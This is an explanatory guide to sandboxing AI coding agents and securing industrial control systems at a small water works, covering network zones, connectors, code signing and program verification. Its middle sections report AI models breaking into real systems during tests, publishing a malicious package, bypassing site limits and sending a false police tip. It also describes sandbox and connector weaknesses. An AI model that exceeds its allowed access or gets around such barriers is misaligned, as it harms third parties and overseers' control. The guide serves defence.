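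A cloud model needs one exception to the block on outside connections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the company's rules for organizations that run cybersecurity tests on its Claude models. By default, the sandbox connects only to the model's service, the access keys stay outside the sandbox, and someone verifies the configuration before every evaluation. A plant can meet the first two rules with a proxy, a program on the host that passes traffic to one address and adds the key itself. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends restricting the lookups that turn website names into addresses, since data can leak through them. Even with these controls, the agent may send anything it reads to the model's provider.

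The sandbox should start with no credentials. NVIDIA advises adding only those that the current task requires, preferably short-lived ones that the agent can't read directly. For Job A, a dummy account called `report_test` can open only the stand-in historian. If that name appears in the real historian's login records, the plant knows that something from the sandbox has reached the real system.

Job A's script will probably use Python packages, which programmers normally download from a public registry. The sandbox should get them from a mirror, a local store of approved packages in fixed versions. Models sometimes invent a plausible package name, and an attacker who registers that name can put anything in the package. If the sandbox installs only from the mirror, the installation fails because the mirror doesn't have that package. Some mirror software fetches missing packages from the public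 registry, so the plant has to turn that feature off. Before approving a package the agent asked for, an engineer should find out who publishes it and whether it existed before the agent named it.

The engineer then copies in only the project files that the job needs. For Job B those are the dosing block, its data types and a list of signals. A full project archive may also contain operator accounts, network addresses and passwords. UK AISI tested how much an agent could learn from this kind of information by asking an agent called OpenClaw to explore its environment, with outside network access blocked except for the route to the language models. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and certificates.

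Exporting the required blocks as text is safer than copying the archive, because a text search can miss a password inside a binary file. If a real password gets into the sandbox, plant staff should change it, even if the agent never seems to have used it.

Shared folders can break the sandbox's isolation because they let code inside it write directly to the host. If a shared folder holds the live TIA Portal project, the agent edits that project before any review gate. Shared folders and the shared clipboard, which virtualization software also offers, should both be turned off. The engineer can attach the input files as a read-only disk and, after the run, copy out only the files the job was meant to produce. *Tracekit Box* automates a similar step, controlling file by file which of the agent's changes may leave the sandbox.

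The agent should run inside the sandbox, along with its extensions and startup scripts. NVIDIA warns that many products isolate only the commands an agent runs. It also says the agent's configuration files should be locked, with no option for a user to approve changes from within the tool, because some of those files can start programs.

The logs belong outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter them. They should record the instructions, every command, every package request, every connection attempt and every file that leaves the sandbox. Someone also has to read them. For a small plant, a ten-minute check of the refused connections and failed installations after each job may be the most useful part of logging.

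Finally, the engineer destroys the sandbox. NVIDIA suggests either creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it on a fixed schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines, so that old passwords and code don't accumulate. At the water works, the engineer can return the machine to the state saved after installation, keeping only the exported code and the logs. Someone has to update that saved state with security fixes from time to time.

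### Test environments connected to the internet

Experienced teams can leave a network route open without noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. In three incidents, the models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic found these incidents in July by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

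In one incident, a document in the exercise told employees to install a Python package that did not exist on the public registry. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name, and in about an hour 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. This shows how little time a plant might have to react, but not how often ordinary programmers are fooled by an invented name, because at least one of the systems was a security scanner that routinely installs new packages.

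These models were attempting break-ins with their usual safeguards off, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a coding agent at a water works would misuse an open connection. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, is closer to ordinary work. It covers actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted forms it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

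Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. It also reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28. Anthropic had earlier suspended live internet access for only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. It has now done so for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behavior.

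The water works example is similar to the practice form. If the stand-in historian crashes and the agent can still reach the real one over the network, it may connect to the real one to finish its report. Removing any route from the sandbox to the real historian prevents this, so a crash only stops the job.

### An acceptance test

AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends writing a sandbox's requirements as testable claims instead of naming a technology. The tests below suit the water works. An engineer should run them inside the sandbox, using the agent's account and tools, because an ordinary command window may have different permissions.

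| Attempt | Pass |
|---|---|
| Open a public website, by name and by numerical address | Both fail, and any attempt that reaches the proxy or firewall appears in its log |
| Reach the model's service through the proxy, then another site through the same proxy | The first works; the proxy refuses the second |
| Connect to test listeners on the office and control networks, on ports 102, 502, 4840 and 44818 | Every connection fails, and no listener records an attempt |
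| Write a file to the host, and paste text from the sandbox into a host program | Neither is possible |
| Log in to the stand-in historian with the dummy account | It works, and the real historian has no such account |
| Install an approved package, then one with a made-up name | The first installs; the second fails, with no request to the public registry |
| Fill the disk and run an endless loop | The sandbox hits its limits and the host keeps working |
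| Compile a correct program and a faulty one, and run the correct one on the test controller | The compiler accepts the first and rejects the second; the outputs match the expected values |
| Leave a marker file, then destroy and rebuild the sandbox | The file is gone and the logs remain |

The four port numbers belong to common industrial protocols. Siemens controllers use 102, Modbus 502, OPC UA 4840 and many Rockwell controllers 44818. The listener is a laptop that answers on those ports. It replaces a real PLC because the test traffic will get through if the barrier is missing, and an old controller may react badly to unexpected traffic. Before the test, the engineer should connect to the listener from a computer that is allowed to reach it, because a listener that is switched off would give the same result as a working barrier.

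If even one forbidden connection succeeds, the sandbox fails, regardless of the other results. The network and file tests take a few minutes and can run from a script before every job. The full set of tests is worth repeating after any change to the host, the virtualization software or the agent.

Before the files go into the sandbox, the engineer does a separate search of the folder for known passwords. The search runs on a trusted computer because it uses a list of the real passwords, and taking that list into the sandbox would leak them.

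Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then try to escape under close supervision and without internet access. A small plant can reasonably have a model do only the configuration review.

### Agents that never enter the sandbox

None of this helps if an engineer installs an agent on the laptop that also connects to the plant. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that the agent can then use whatever the logged-in user can, including SCADA screens and remote access. In one of the article's invented scenarios, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent deletes production records from a shared drive that looked unused. The article is an opinion piece with no figures on how common such agents are, but the mechanism is simple enough that the risk should be taken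 seriously.

The article recommends tighter access control. On a laptop, that could mean giving the engineer an everyday account that can run new tools but can't connect to the plant, and a second account, or preferably a second computer, that can connect to the plant but runs only programs on an approved list. Windows can enforce that list. The plant can also block the addresses of the main AI services on engineering workstations.

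Rules alone are likely to fail if the sandbox is inconvenient to use. Someone who has to wait two days for a virtual machine will use a laptop instead, so a ready-made virtual machine with the compiler and test controller installed should be available on request.

Unapproved agents leave some traces. A workstation may start contacting a model provider, a new connector may appear in the list of installed programs, or a project may change hundreds of times in an hour under one engineer's name. A model that runs entirely on a laptop produces no traffic to a provider, so the plant needs to check installed programs as well as network records.

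## Separating the sandbox from the control network

Even with a closed sandbox, Job A needs measurements from the historian once it leaves the sandbox and runs every Monday, and Job B's code has to get into the dosing controller. These two flows should take separate routes, because if one connection carries both, a script that only needs to read pump data also has a path to the controllers.

### Zones and conduits

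Engineers usually plan these routes in the terms of IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries. It recommends restricting the paths to those the plant strictly needs. At the water works, the zones might look like this:

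| Zone | What is in it | Connections it may start |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Agent, compiler, test controller | To the model's service, through the proxy |
| Office | Manager's computer, the server that runs Job A | Queries to the historian's copy; remote sessions to the jump host |
| DMZ | Copy of the historian, jump host | From the jump host to the engineering workstation, only while a job is open |
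| Supervision | SCADA server, historian, engineering workstation | Readings to the historian's copy; commands and programs to the controllers |
| Control | PLCs for the well pump and the dosing pump | None outside the zone |

A jump host is a guarded computer that remote engineers must go through to reach the plant. The sandbox has no connection to any plant zone, so someone has to carry files across by hand.

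Zones can be smaller than the levels of the Purdue model. Both PLCs are at level 1, but the plant could put the dosing controller in its own zone that accepts connections only from the SCADA server and the engineering workstation. A fault or an intruder in the well pump's controller would then have no direct network path to the dosing controller.

On April 29, 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and four other US departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access just because of where it is on the network, and that defenders plan as if an intruder were already inside. CISA still calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in operational technology (OT), but warns that it "alone is not foolproof". People carry files across air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write firewall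 rules that allow too much.

The guide also recommends that plants keep office logins separate from control logins. Otherwise, an agent that obtains an engineer's office password may also have the password to the engineering workstation.

An ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline. An engineer can instead test the conduits by reading the firewall rules, recording the traffic passively for a few weeks and comparing the two. A rule that no traffic used in that time may be removable, although some conduits carry traffic only once a year.

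### Copying the historian

Job A should query the replica, a copy of the historian in the DMZ. NCSC recommends filling the replica through a one-way transfer and having office systems query it through a secure web interface. Connections should start inside the control network so that the plant needs no ports open to the outside.

The cheaper way to fill the replica is to have a program on the historian open a connection to it and push each new reading, while the firewall blocks any connection started from the replica's side. But once an ordinary network connection is open, it carries traffic both ways, because the receiver has to confirm what has arrived. An intruder who controls the replica could send something harmful back in a reply, and one mistaken firewall rule could allow connections in from the office network.

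A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, rules out both problems. It typically has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fiber and only a light sensor on the other side, so no setting can make data flow backward. NCSC adds that a diode guarantees only the direction of flow and does not check what the data contains. Using two diodes facing opposite ways, with software on the trusted side processing whatever comes in, largely defeats the purpose, and NCSC calls this an anti-pattern.

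For one weekly report at a small water works, pushing the data out through a well-maintained firewall is probably enough. A hardware one-way gateway is easier to justify when several office systems need live data or the plant is a likely target. In an emergency, it also lets the plant cut every other connection and still send readings out.

The replica can stop receiving data without anyone noticing, especially behind a one-way gateway, where it cannot request missing readings. If the transfer fails at noon on Saturday, Job A's Monday report will cover five and a half days instead of seven. If the pumps run evenly, the report will show a drop of about 21 percent in electricity use, which a manager could easily mistake for a real saving. The historian should therefore send a heartbeat, a signal that changes every minute, and Job A should not produce a report if the heartbeat has a gap.

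### Query load, units and time stamps

Suppose the historian stores 2,000 signals once a second, or about 1.2 billion readings a week. Job A needs a week of hourly values for two pumps, which is 336 rows. An agent may write a query that fetches everything and picks out the two pumps afterward, because that works on the small stand-in database in the sandbox. On the replica, the same query could run for hours.

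The operators' trend charts would keep working, since they use the original historian, but the replica's other users would have to wait. The database administrator should set server limits on rows, running time and simultaneous queries. If Job A exceeds a limit, it then stops with an error showing which limit it hit, and the engineer can correct the query.

Unit errors are harder to notice because the script still produces a number. A historian might record a pump's power in kilowatts every 15 minutes, and a script might add up these readings as if they were kilowatt-hours. In an hour at a steady 30 kilowatts, the four readings add up to 120, but the pump used only 30 kilowatt-hours. A ceiling catches many such errors. A pump that draws at most 30 kilowatts can't use more than 5,040 kilowatt-hours in a week, so Job A should reject any larger figure. If the pump runs less than a quarter of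 the time, a fourfold error stays under the ceiling, so someone should also compare the first few reports with the electricity bill.

Time stamps cause smaller errors that can last for years. Historians often return times in UTC. In a town five hours behind UTC, a week that starts at midnight UTC on Monday starts at 7 p.m. on Sunday local time. The weekly total hardly changes, because the script has swapped one Sunday evening for another, but the daily figures are wrong. The costs are also wrong if electricity is cheaper at night.

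The replica should keep each reading's unit, time zone and quality flag, which marks whether the sensor was working. If an export drops the flags, a zero from a failed sensor looks like a valid reading.

### Why the server has to enforce read-only access

Job A's read-only account protects the plant only if the server that holds the data enforces the limit. According to MathWorks' *AVEVA PI Server Access*, a standard engineering toolbox can both read and write data in PI, AVEVA's widely used historian. An engineer who installs the toolbox to read energy data also gets its write functions, so whether the historian accepts a write depends on the account.

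An engineer can test this in a minute by logging in with Job A's account and trying to write to an unused dummy signal. The server should refuse the write and record the attempt.

Many controllers can't separate read access from write access because their protocols have no accounts, so a computer that can read a value from a controller can usually change one too. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) explains that Modbus, one of the oldest and most common of these protocols, got a version with security features only in 2018, and that few plants use that version because control equipment lasts so long.

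A firewall can partly make up for this if it inspects the commands inside the traffic, allowing read requests and blocking write requests. NCSC notes that the firewall has to decrypt encrypted traffic first, so the plant must be able to trust the firewall completely. For Job A, having no conduit to the controllers is simpler.

OPC UA, a newer standard for exchanging industrial data, has logins and can set permissions on individual values. But a client can read, write or monitor through the same connection, which is why *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) uses it to let people control machines in plain language. OPC UA also has methods, which are functions that a client can call on a machine, and *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes giving these to AI agents as tools. If an administrator makes every value read-only but forgets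 to restrict the methods, an agent may still be able to start a motor.

### The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers

Five US agencies warned on August 19, 2026 about an active campaign against Siemens S7 controllers, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026). Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts use snap7, a free library that can read and write these controllers' memory, configuration and programs. Water is among the sectors the attackers target most.

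The agencies judge that the attackers are studying controllers and preparing for later disruption. The advisory is about intruders, but the library works the same way for everyone. If an engineer asks a coding agent for a script that logs the tank level directly from the PLC, the agent may well choose snap7. Even if the script contains only read commands, the library also lets it write wherever the controller doesn't block writes, so a later edit or a bug that calls the wrong function could change the pump's start level.

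The NSA advises plants to look for snap7 outside approved engineering workstations, Python scripts that communicate with controllers, and write commands outside planned maintenance. These searches work poorly if the plant's own scripts do the same things, because an intruder's fake monitoring tool is hard to pick out among a dozen real ones. If every reporting script uses the replica instead, the plant can raise an alarm whenever a script contacts a controller.

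The other advice is less specific to AI. Plants should list their controllers, install security updates, make sure no controller is reachable from the internet, and turn on the controllers' built-in password protection. The agencies specifically address owners who depend on outside contractors, because a contractor may have set up remote access the owner doesn't know about.

### AI connectors to plant data

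Vendors and volunteers are now linking language models directly to historians and SCADA servers, mostly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to tools. AVEVA (2026) presented a connector for one of its historians in September. AVEVA's *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries* describes how that company built an MCP connector for PI so that staff who monitor its gas turbines around the world can query the data in ordinary language.

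A manager with such a connector might not need Job A. A model would then write a new query for every question, and nobody would review the queries before they ran. The server's load limits and read-only account would matter more than they do for a fixed script.

Ignition, a SCADA platform, shows how much the permissions can vary. Its maker, Inductive Automation (2025), announced an official connector meant to give AI systems access to sensor values, databases, configuration and design tools. An early version is available, and the company plans the full release for February 2027.

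The early version of the connector comes with no tools, so users write their own as scripts. According to Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, the sample setup exposes every tool in a project, although an administrator can list particular ones instead. Calling a tool `read_tags` doesn't make it read-only, because that depends on how its author wrote it. On the company's forum, some customers describe loosening security settings to get a connection working. They switched off the requirement for encrypted connections, in at least one case on a test system, and one tried opening the connector to the public. Settings like these tend to carry over from a test server to a production one unless someone has a list of what to change back.

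Socket's *ignition-mcp* documents a volunteer-built connector with 43 tools for the same platform. The documentation describes the connector as read-only by default, but that default is a setting in the connector's own configuration, and users are instructed to give its key both read and write access to the SCADA server. Anyone who has the key can bypass the connector and write to the server directly. The connector also requires a confirmation with every write, but the assistant fills it in after the user agrees, so it can also fill it in by mistake when the user has not agreed.

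Another volunteer connector, Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server*, disables writing unless the user turns it on with a start-up option. Its documentation warns that the write tools can move real equipment, but its example of a live connection logs in as `admin`. With that login, the start-up option is the main safeguard against the model sending commands to the plant.

Other designs are more cautious. Pkg Stats' *indyiq-pi-mcp* lists a PI connector with only read tools. According to pacsys, a connector to ACNET, a control system for particle accelerators, refuses every write unless its operator has set a policy naming the permitted devices. The policy can also limit the values written. But it stops being a boundary if an agent can edit the policy file or use the operator's login in some other way.

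Connectors can also merge the two flows that the plant wanted to keep apart. Inductive Automation asked people who downloaded an early version of its connector how they wanted to use it, and about 80 percent chose help building projects, such as writing scripts and operator screens. Socket's connector can query a week of history and deploy a new operator screen to the live server over the same link. Deploying the screen moves the job from class 2 to class 3 in the five-class scheme, and the screen may go live without passing any gate.

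A plant that wants a connector should point it at the replica for questions about data and at a test copy of the SCADA server for project work. The plant should use a separate account for each and keep the keys where the agent can't read them. Under CISA's December 2025 guidance, any new connection for an AI system should go through the plant's existing DMZ or jump host. The guidance also recommends a staging area that records what passes through it, which would show the plant what its AI provider has received.

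### Bringing approved code in

Job B's code travels in the opposite direction, after the checks and the approval that later sections describe. It needs a route that delivers exactly the approved version to the right controller. The engineer starts by putting the exported source file into a package with a short description:

```
file           DosePump.scl
fingerprint    9f2c41...
controller     PLC-2 (dosing)
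compiler       same version as in the test
change ticket  0417
approved by    J. Ortiz
```

The fingerprint is a long number calculated from the file, and changing even one character changes the number. The approver signs the package with a private digital key, ideally stored on a small hardware device that never enters the sandbox. If the agent could reach the key, it could approve its own work. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the key holder signed it, but doesn't show whether the dose is right.

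The package then goes to a transfer station, a computer used only to check files entering the plant. CISA recommends verifying signatures before allowing access to removable media, encrypting the data, restricting who may use such media and auditing their use. At the water works, the engineer could bring the package on one USB stick and take the checked copy away on another reserved for plant computers.

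The station should accept only expected file types. NCSC favors simple data formats that software can compare with a known good structure. A text file with one block of Structured Text is easy to check this way. A complete project archive is much harder to check because it may contain thousands of files in formats that only the vendor's software can read, and opening it may run some of its contents.

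A remote engineer uses the jump host instead of a USB stick. CISA describes it as the only entry point for remote access, with two-factor login, security updates and constant monitoring. Products made for OT can also record the session and limit it to certain hours. The engineer sees the engineering workstation's screen through the jump host. The plant has turned off file copying and the shared clipboard in the remote session, so the package arrives through the transfer station.

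Some AI agents can now see a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. Once an engineer has logged in to a remote session, an agent running on the same laptop can click inside that session just as the engineer can. NCSC's browse-down principle requires the computer used to manage a system to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. A laptop with a general-purpose agent on it doesn't meet that requirement, so remote engineers need a separate computer for plant work.

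A named person then loads the program from their own account, during an agreed period and under a change ticket. NSA recommends watching for configuration changes that have no matching ticket, which is possible only if legitimate changes have tickets. CISA advises a full backup immediately before and after the change. Preferably, the person who loads the code is not the approver, and the agent has no account on the workstation.

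The loader should check that the fingerprint matches and that the package is going to the right controller. If the loader spots a mistake in the code, the package has to go back, because a quick correction at the workstation would put an untested, unsigned version into the controller.

This procedure is hard to follow in an emergency, such as a pump failure at 3 a.m., when there is no time to wait for a signature. Plants keep emergency "break-glass" accounts for such cases, and NCSC wants each use to trigger the highest level of alarm. Staff may also be tempted to use these accounts to load a fix that a chat assistant has just suggested. The plant should record any code loaded this way, run the skipped checks on it the next morning, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

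### Mode switches and access levels

Many controllers have a physical switch, often with a key, that determines whether they accept a new program. In the run position, the controller executes its program and rejects changes to it. In the program position, it accepts changes, and many controllers have a third position that lets the engineering software set the mode. The switch is one of the strongest deterministic boundaries a plant can have, because AI-generated code cannot physically move it.

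The switch's effect depends on the controller model. On some newer controllers, it only starts and stops the program and doesn't block downloads. Even where it does block them, operators can normally still change setpoints, because they need to do that while the plant is running. The switch would therefore keep an unapproved version of Job B out of the dosing controller, but it would not stop the third line that an agent added to Job A, which writes a new start level for the well pump.

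Access levels are the controller's own software permissions, usually protected by passwords. NSA recommends turning them on for every S7 controller, with write protection or read and write protection, and allowing engineering software to connect only from authorized workstations. Protection against program changes may still allow changes to values, so an engineer should try loading a program without the password, and then writing a single value, on a test controller with the same settings.

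For Job B, one engineer can turn the key at the cabinet while another loads the program from the workstation. They then compare the program in the controller with the approved one, turn the key back to run mode and remove it.

People leave key switches out of the run position for convenience. A pumping station may be an hour's drive away, and an engineer who expects to make three rounds of adjustments doesn't want to make the trip three times. Many controllers report the switch's position, so the SCADA software can raise an alarm when a key has been out of the run position for more than an hour. Even if nobody responds to the alarm, the plant has a record of how long the controller was open to changes.

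### How much risk do good zones leave?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants which follow IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones block all communication the plant has not explicitly allowed, including any between an AI feature and systems outside its zone.

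The argument is largely sound for AI built into control products, which is what he was discussing. If a new version of the SCADA software tries to send plant data to a cloud model, the firewall blocks it. The same rule stops an outside agent from reaching the dosing controller. But AI-written code in a PLC doesn't need to communicate with anything outside its zone, so the argument covers much less of the risk from that code.

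Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and showed that harmful code can reach a plant without a network connection. It spread partly on USB sticks and in the project files of Siemens's engineering software, so engineers could carry it in during normal work. On an infected workstation, it altered the code sent to the controllers and hid the changes from anyone who read the program back. A plant that compares the controller's program with the approved version should therefore also do so from a second computer, because an infected workstation can show a match when the programs differ.

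In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch that would probably have blocked the intruders' code, but someone had left it in the program position, so the controllers accepted new code while the plant was running. The attack came to light because the intruders' code caused a fault and the safety controllers shut the plant down.

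Reynolds could fairly reply that neither plant was following the current standards. Besides zones, IEC 62443 covers how vendors develop their products and how plants control access. But his claim is about plants that follow the whole standard, and many don't. CISA says that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. The attackers in the S7 campaign find their targets with public internet scanning services, which works only because some controllers are exposed.

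Staff also bring in AI tools without approval. Food Engineering cites a 2025 IBM study in which 20 percent of respondents had suffered a data breach through such tools. The figure covers whole companies, so the rate on control networks may be quite different. Still, a zone diagram won't show a connector that an engineer installed after the diagram was drawn.

Suppose the water works has set up its zones correctly, sends the historian's data out through a one-way gateway, and keeps every key in the run position. Job B's dosing formula still assumes the wrong unit for the flow meter, as in the earlier example, but nobody notices and the approver signs the package.

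Every barrier between the sandbox and the control network can work as intended and still let a faulty formula through. The signature is valid, and the transfer station finds no malware because there is none. The jump host records an authorized engineer's session under a proper change ticket, and a colleague turns the key at the agreed time. The controller then starts to inject too little chlorine. Cutting the plant off from all outside networks would not correct the dose, because the faulty formula is already running inside the PLC.

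## Checking the program by compiler, proof and test controller

Four automatic checks examine what the program does, which the network barriers don't. The compiler checks that the text is a valid program, static rules search it for risky patterns, a model checker looks for a sequence of inputs that leads to a bad result, and a test controller runs the program on chosen readings. An agent can run all four in the sandbox on every draft. The plant should then repeat them on the final version, on a computer the agent can't change.

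### Compiling

A compiler turns the source text into instructions that the controller can execute. It looks up the declaration of every variable and compares the types, so it rejects a misspelled signal name or an attempt to store text in a numeric variable. When it builds the whole project, it also checks that a new block is compatible with the blocks that call it.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, measured how often programs that compile are still wrong. They prepared 301 Structured Text tasks, each with a reference program hidden from the models. Then they ran each model's program and the reference on the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84 percent of the 9,632 attempts compiled but only 72 percent behaved like the reference, so about one compiled program in seven was wrong.

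Better models write more programs that compile, but their compiled programs are only slightly more likely to be correct. Of the compiled programs that GPT-5.5 wrote in one go, 87 percent were correct, against 85 percent for the weakest model in the study. Newer models may do better. The length of the reference program made a larger difference. Programs written in one go passed 87 percent of the time when the reference had at most 20 lines, and less than half the time when it had more than 80.

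A reviewer sorted 157 of the programs that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. The most common mistakes were in updating outputs (27 percent), arithmetic or limits (22 percent), and timing or call order (16 percent). For example, a program may call a timer one line before it sets the timer's inputs, so the timer uses values from the previous scan. This compiles because the two lines are valid in either order.

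### Static rules

A static rule is a pattern that software looks for in the code without running it. For Job B, the change to the dosing pump, the rules might forbid the block from writing to any output except the dosing pump's, writing to that output in two places, or dividing by a variable that could be zero. The dosing formula breaks the last rule because it divides by the solution strength, which an operator could enter as zero. Some controllers would then stop with a fault, and others would carry on with a meaningless number.

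Another useful rule bans loops with no fixed limit on iterations. An endless loop would keep the PLC from finishing its scan, so its outputs would stay frozen until the watchdog timer halted the program.

Rules of this kind are fast and produce the same result every time, but they match text, so they also flag code that is fine. Suppose the plant requires every `IF` that sets an output to have an `ELSE`, so that no path leaves the output at its old value. The five-line well pump program breaks that rule so that the pump keeps its state between the start and stop levels. The engineer can record an exception with a reason, but once there are dozens of exceptions, staff will soon stop reading them.

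### Searching for a bad sequence of inputs

Suppose the agent's draft for Job B contains the lines below. `TankLow` comes from a switch in the tank that holds the chlorine solution. If the tank empties, running dry can damage the pump, and untreated water would go out while the pump seemed to the operators to be working.

```
IF WaterFlowing AND NOT TankLow THEN
    PumpRun := TRUE;
ELSIF NOT WaterFlowing THEN
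    PumpRun := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The plant wants this property: the pump never runs while the tank-low switch is on. In a form that software can check, the following must be true at the end of every scan:

```
NOT (PumpRun AND TankLow)
```

An engineer who starts with the pump off and tries all four combinations of the two inputs will find nothing wrong, because whenever `TankLow` is on, the first condition fails and the pump stays off.

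A model checker doesn't try inputs one at a time. It treats them as unknowns and turns the program into a logical formula. For one scan, the lines above amount to this:

```
new PumpRun = WaterFlowing AND (NOT TankLow OR old PumpRun)
```

In bounded model checking, the tool makes one copy of the formula for each scan and uses the result of one copy as the old value in the next. A solver, which is software that finds values to make a formula true, then looks for inputs that break the property. With one scan and the pump initially off, there are none. With two scans, the solver finds this:

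| Scan | `WaterFlowing` | `TankLow` | `PumpRun` at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | on |
| 2 | on | on | on |

In scan 2 neither branch applies, so the pump keeps running on an empty tank. This sequence is called a counterexample. The engineer can replay it on the test controller, and the agent can use it to correct the draft. A single line is enough:

```
PumpRun := WaterFlowing AND NOT TankLow;
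```

The solver now finds no violation in 2 scans or in 200, but 200 scans of 10 milliseconds cover only two seconds of operation. To cover the rest, some tools use k-induction. The base case shows that no violation occurs in the first k scans. The inductive step shows that after any k scans in a row without a violation, the next scan can't have one. If both hold, the property holds for every scan. For the corrected line, k = 1 is enough, because the line turns the pump off whenever `TankLow` is on, regardless of what happened in earlier scans.

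Some programs need a larger k. This one steps through a sequence, and the property is that `Step` never equals 5:

```
IF Step = 3 THEN
    Step := 0;
ELSE
    Step := Step + 1;
END_IF;
```

Starting from 0, `Step` goes up to 3 and back to 0, so the property is true. The proof still fails with k = 1 because the inductive step must cover every value that satisfies the property, including 4, which the program never reaches but which would lead to 5. With k = 2, the two scans before a 5 would have to end with 3 and then 4. The program sends 3 to 0, so no such pair exists and the proof succeeds. If no k the tool tries is large enough, it reports "unknown", which is neither a proof nor a counterexample.

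Even a complete proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The line `PumpRun := FALSE;` also satisfies the tank-low property, so the plant needs a second property requiring the pump to run when water is flowing and the tank isn't low. Neither property covers the size of the dose. The proof is also about the variable `TankLow`, not the actual liquid level. If a wire breaks and the input stays off, the pump can run dry without violating either property. And if another block in the project writes to `PumpRun` later in the same scan, a proof about this block alone doesn't hold for the controller.

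The best-established open-source tool is PLCverif, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used since 2019. It reads Siemens's version of Structured Text, and it found faults in one of CERN's accelerator protection systems that manual review had missed. By default it searches a limited number of scans. It can also produce proofs that cover any number of scans, but these become slow when a program contains large integers. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a successor that uses k-induction and reads both ladder logic and Structured Text.

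Dantas and colleagues have tried the tool on only one Structured Text program so far, and the result shows how easily a property can be misstated. The program starts motor A, then a timer switches over to motor B. One property forbids the motors from running together, and the tool proved that the program satisfies it. The other forbids B from running without A, and the tool found a violation in about a tenth of a second. Dantas and colleagues call this a real safety defect that lasts for one scan. But the two properties together forbid B from running at all, and the code as printed leaves B running alone until someone presses stop, which seems to be its purpose. Before relying on a proof, an engineer should have the tool confirm that the machine can still reach the states it needs for its job.

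### Running it on a test controller

A test controller executes the compiled program, so the test uses the vendor's arithmetic and timers, which a model checker only approximates. The engineer forces the inputs by overriding the sensor readings in the controller's memory with test values, and the program runs as if the sensors had sent those values.

This check can catch the unit error in Job B, but only if the expected result comes from outside the code. The meter's datasheet says it reports liters a second. An engineer who has read it and forces the reading to 20 will expect a dose of 0.72 liters an hour, see 0.2 and find the error. Someone who wrongly assumes that the meter reports cubic meters an hour will enter the same flow as 72, see the expected 0.72 and pass the faulty program. Whoever writes the test should therefore work from the datasheet and, as with safety logic, not see the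 draft.

The test should also compare the outputs after every scan. Chen and colleagues give the example of a shift register, which moves a row of on-off values along by one place at each pulse. GPT-4o's code assigned the four places in the wrong order, so one new value filled them all at once. The outputs were wrong in scans 12 and 13, but a reset in scan 14 made them match the reference again, so the code would have passed a test that compared only the final outputs.

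Comparing only the last scan missed 98 of the 157 wrong programs in the study. Comparing every fifth scan missed 34, or 22 percent, and this share ranged from 12 to 28 percent depending on the starting scan. An output that is wrong for 10 milliseconds may not move a dosing pump, but it can advance a counter or set an alarm that stays on. Recording every scan takes few resources on a software PLC.

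A model can write the tests too. Chen and colleagues had each model write tests from the requirement, then write five programs in a separate session without seeing those tests, and kept the program that did best on them. The share of correct programs rose from 75 to 83 percent. Among the programs that compiled, about one in eight was still wrong, partly because the model can misread the requirement in the same way when writing the tests and the code. Model-written tests are useful for choosing between drafts, but a plant shouldn't accept a program based on those tests alone.

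Forced inputs don't react to the program. Even if the pump runs for an hour, the tank-low switch stays where the engineer set it. Testing the whole loop requires a simulated plant, like the one *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects to generated programs.

### Systems that generate and check

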